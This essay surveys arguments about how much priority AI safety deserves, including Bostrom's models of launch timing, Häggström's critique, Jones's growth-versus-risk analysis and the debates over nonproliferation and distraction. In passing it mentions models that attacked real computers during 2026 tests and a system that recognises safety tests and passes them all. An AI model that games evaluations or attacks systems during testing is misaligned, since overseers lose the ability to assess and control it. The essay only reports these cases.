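The answer does not depend on *r*. Someone who puts the risk at 20% a century and someone who puts it at 0.1% should place the same value on cutting it by a tenth. The second person thinks there is less risk to remove, but expects humanity to last much longer if it survives, and the two effects cancel. This doesn't justify AI safety work for people who are sceptical only about AI risk, though. If AI accounts for a hundredth of the total risk, halving the AI risk cuts the total by just 0.5%.

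The usual reply is that risk won't stay constant. Many longtermists think humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, and that anyone who gets through it will be much safer. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, for example, or they might settle other planets. Suppose the risk is 20% a century now and later falls to 0.1%:

| When the risk falls to 0.1% a century | Gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
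|---|---|
| Never | 0.1v |
| After 20 dangerous centuries | 0.4v |
| After 10 dangerous centuries | 2.8v |
| After this century | 20v |

If the danger ends with this century, the same safety work is worth 200 times as much as it would be under constant risk. Most of that extra value disappears if the danger lasts for 20 centuries, because humanity probably won't survive until the safe period. Thorstad therefore thinks his opponents' argument works only if the risk falls both soon and very far, and he doubts they have good enough reasons to expect that.

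People who expect superintelligence have better reasons than most to predict such a fall, because superintelligence could change the world within decades. Those who think AI will be a normal technology have less reason to believe that one century will be decisive.

Opponents of Thorstad might reply that they needn't be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will fall after this century to one in a million per century. If it does, cutting today's risk by a tenth is worth 20,000v, so that chance alone adds 20v to the expected value of the cut. But nearly all the value then comes from a future that even they consider very unlikely, and they could make the total as large as they liked by imagining a still safer future, just as Pascal's mugger can by promising a larger reward.

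## What does giving safety priority cost?

Research and testing take money and the time of skilled people who could be doing something else. A $1 billion-a-year programme would cost each American about $3 a year, and if it achieved nothing, little else would be lost. Delaying advanced AI can do far more harm, because people who would have benefited from it may die waiting. Restrictions on who may build or use AI take away freedom and can protect a few large companies from competition.

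A good argument against a moratorium doesn't justify closing a testing institute, because someone could oppose all licences and pauses and still want to double the safety research budget.

### The price of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that a successful superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to spread the fear that AI could destroy humanity, compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

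In his simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence now or never does. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

**(1 − p) × years of life after a successful launch > years of life without one**

Bostrom puts the years without superintelligence at 40 and the years with it at 1,400, so launching is better whenever *p* is below 97%.

The 40-year figure is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus its median age, a little over 30. The 1,400-year figure is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that rate would live 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. The arithmetic is right, and an error in the 40-year figure would hardly matter, since doubling it lowers the threshold only to 94%.

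The 1,400 figure is much more doubtful. It is based on the assumptions that any superintelligence that doesn't kill people will stop them ageing, and that everyone will get the treatment. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. If it had a 1 in 10 chance of stopping ageing and otherwise added nothing, the threshold would be 77%.

An average also doesn't show how the extra years are distributed. Bostrom notes that *p* can stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass the test, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, but hardly anyone would accept it.

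### How safety progress changes the answer

Nobody has to choose between now and never. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion every year, while each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch. Another year's wait is worthwhile, roughly, when

**r × p > 2.5% × (1 − p)**

where *p* is the current risk and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The left side is the risk that a year's work removes. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. At a 10% risk, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 2.2 percentage points to be worth it.

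The exact formula in the paper's appendix gives these results:

| Fall in risk each year | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The waits are longest in the middle of the table, because there is no point in waiting for safety work that achieves very little, and very fast work is soon finished.

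In the model, a high risk is worth accepting only when safety work reduces it slowly. If the risk falls by 1% a year, launching immediately is worth a 50% chance of killing everyone, because waiting would barely improve the odds. If it falls by 50% a year, launching at any risk above 3.4% is a mistake.

So accepting a high risk in Bostrom's model doesn't imply doing less safety work. Starting from a 50% risk, a person's life expectancy is 700 years if the risk falls by 1% a year, but about 1,060 years if it falls by 20%. Each percentage point that researchers cut from the risk at launch adds 14 years to a person's life expectancy, but it would add less than five months if people could expect only 40 more years. Bostrom takes the rate of safety progress as given and doesn't ask what it would cost to raise it, but anyone who believes his numbers should want to spend heavily on safety research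 that causes no delay.

### Discounting and diminishing returns

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, an expected 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. Bostrom also considers the case where life after superintelligence is twice as good. He allows for diminishing returns too, so that doubling the amount of life a person can expect makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable.

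The table below adds these assumptions one at a time, using his formulas:

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is never launching | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Discount of 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life afterwards is also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Extra life also has diminishing returns | 61% | About 8 years |

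An ordinary discount rate cuts the 97% figure by more than half. It changes the optimal delay much less, which supports Bostrom's view that delays of many decades are rarely worthwhile for people alive today.

But those people don't all have the same interests. If the risk falls by 10% a year and all years count equally, someone who can expect 10 more years of life should want to launch once the risk is below 48%, while someone who can expect 70 more should wait until it is below 11%. Bostrom thinks a policy that gives priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

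He also accepts that good anti-ageing medicine from any other source would justify waiting longer. If people became confident that ageing would soon slow by 90%, most of them could reasonably wait 50 years for a safer launch. He does not assign a probability to this in his main calculations, although weaker AI might help to bring it about.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In his more elaborate models, Bostrom separates the time spent developing AGI from any pause between having it and deploying it fully. He assumes that safety work would go fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers could study the real system, stay fast for about another year, and then slow down. A pause soon after AGI is developed would therefore remove more risk per month than a pause today.

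This is the reasoning behind his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause, typically for months or a few years, before deploying it at scale. In many of his scenarios, it is even best to speed up development before the pause.

The burst of safety progress is assumed, but it is plausible because the finished system could itself help with the research. It is less clear who would pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. The system must also be harmless while researchers study it, but in 2026 several companies' models attacked real computers during tests.

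Another of Bostrom's models includes safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing, which gives a better expected result than any launch date fixed in advance. Testing is therefore worthwhile even for a developer in a hurry. But a system that recognised the tests could pass them all, and Bostrom warns that tests help only if decision-makers act on the results.

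He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries, or into the military if governments exempted national security. If computers and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress could be explosive once the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. But he thinks a failed campaign for a pause could increase funding for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

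### Who gets a say?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position he finds in the paper abhorrent. He objects that it leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and that it reduces people's interests almost entirely to their own well-being. He writes that ordinary people will think it mad to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years.

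Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out: readers will conclude that they should hurry, but Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom has answered similar objections from other readers. He says he would not defend this moral view as the correct one, but thinks it could be part of a more complicated view and is worth examining separately. He thinks governments already act more as if they serve living citizens than as if they serve everyone who might ever exist. He notes that although concern for one's children favours waiting, concern for one's parents favours hurrying. He admits that people might well quote the paper as general support for acceleration.

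The highest risk at which an immediate launch is best depends heavily on the moral view, and Bostrom examines one view at a time. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year and a delay does not harm future generations. If only people alive today count, the threshold is 19%. It drops to about 10% if future generations together count as much as people alive today, and to 2% if they count ten times as much. A reader doesn't have to care about trillions of future people to want a much safer launch than Bostrom's model implies.

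On consent, Bostrom expects imperfect and not fully legitimate processes to settle the matter anyway, so that in his view the practical question is which way to nudge them. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection, because Bostrom himself uses surgery as his comparison, and surgeons need the patient's permission.

### Wealth and long life

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), written before his paper on safety spending, examines how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. It finds much lower acceptable risks.

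Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. A year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year, and this multiple rises as people get richer. Jones shows that society should switch the AI off when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5. The multiple is already higher than that, so society shouldn't switch the AI on at all.

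How long the AI should run depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that well-being levels off faster. Under one standard version, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

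Jones then considers an AI that carries a one-time risk at the start. On the same standard assumption, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the justified risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. This is because a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of being killed, while more money is worth less and less to people who are already rich.

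Most of the gap between Jones and Bostrom therefore comes from what they expect AI to provide. Anyone who thinks it will make people much richer without making them live much longer should accept a risk of a few per cent at most.

Jones left out safety work and delay, and wrote that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added both. He looked at a six-month pause that reduces the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, the pause reduced the value of the future by around 0.4% because it postponed growth. In the most favourable case, it increased that value by 3.27%. He later found that an error in his separate calculation of the best length of pause had made it miss some cases where pausing is worthwhile.

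### Limiting who may build AI

Export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on releasing model weights aim to keep powerful AI in few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach "nonproliferation" in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and argue that it creates dangers of its own. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

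One leaked model could also defeat such a policy, and a government that had counted on secrecy might have neglected its other defences. Only employees of a few companies would have the access needed to study the safety of the most advanced systems. As training became cheaper, governments would need ever harsher surveillance to enforce the limits.

People who fear the uncontrolled spread of AI reply that it gives expert knowledge to anyone who wants it. Swoboda and colleagues describe how researchers used a drug-discovery AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

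Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose each group with access to a powerful model has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The annual risk is 0.01% with 10 such groups and 9.5% with 10,000. But restricting access to 10 groups helps less if having so much power and so few rivals makes each of them more dangerous. If each has a 1 in 100 chance per year, the annual risk is 9.6%, about the same as with 10,000 of the safer groups.

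Narayanan and Kapoor accept that controlling a superintelligence unavoidably conflicts with protecting against people who abuse AI. The first goal calls for central authority, but the second means spreading power and defensive tools widely. They worry more about misuse. The probability of catastrophe matters more for restrictions than for research funding, because a restriction that helps in one future can do harm in another.

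Restrictions differ greatly in how much freedom they take away. Requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders affects few people, whereas requiring a licence to train large models affects a whole industry.

### Does safety work speed up AI?

A different worry is that some safety research mainly helps companies build better products. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly to teach AI goals that nobody can write down precisely. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which set off the present AI boom, was trained with the same method.

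Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not object to this kind of work, likewise call alignment "instrumental" in the commercial use of language models. Publishing safety evaluations could also help rival developers, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's assessment.

It is much harder to show that AI would have arrived later without safety researchers. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, and somebody would probably have found a way before long.

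Even if a safety project did speed up AGI, it wouldn't necessarily be harmful. If other safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, bringing AGI forward by six months leaves the risk about 5% higher. A project that causes this speed-up but removes 20% of the risk still lowers the total, while one that removes only 2% raises it. On Bostrom's view, the earlier arrival would also save lives.

The criticism applies most strongly to research that makes models more obedient and easier to sell, and only weakly to computer security, incident reporting or research on how to stop an untrustworthy model from doing damage. A funder who takes it seriously can move money to those projects without spending less overall.

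### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Safety work also competes for attention. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. If the editorial is right, giving priority to extinction risk draws attention away from present risks, a loss that budgets don't measure.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control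 group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group:

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
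| AI's capacity to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The −0.42, the only result that points towards distraction, narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. Judging from the reported significance level, the June result is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, so any distraction of this kind is probably small. In June, every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe.

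These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. They can't show whether years of such coverage change what newspapers print, what foundations fund or what parliaments debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

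Swoboda and colleagues looked at what institutions did and found the Distraction Argument largely unsupported. Governor Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the examples.

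Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Britain made a choice of this kind in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the new body would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government was turning towards crime and national security, so fear of extinction may have had little to do with the decision. But the Institute has limited staff, and those studying how to control superintelligence are not available to study discrimination.
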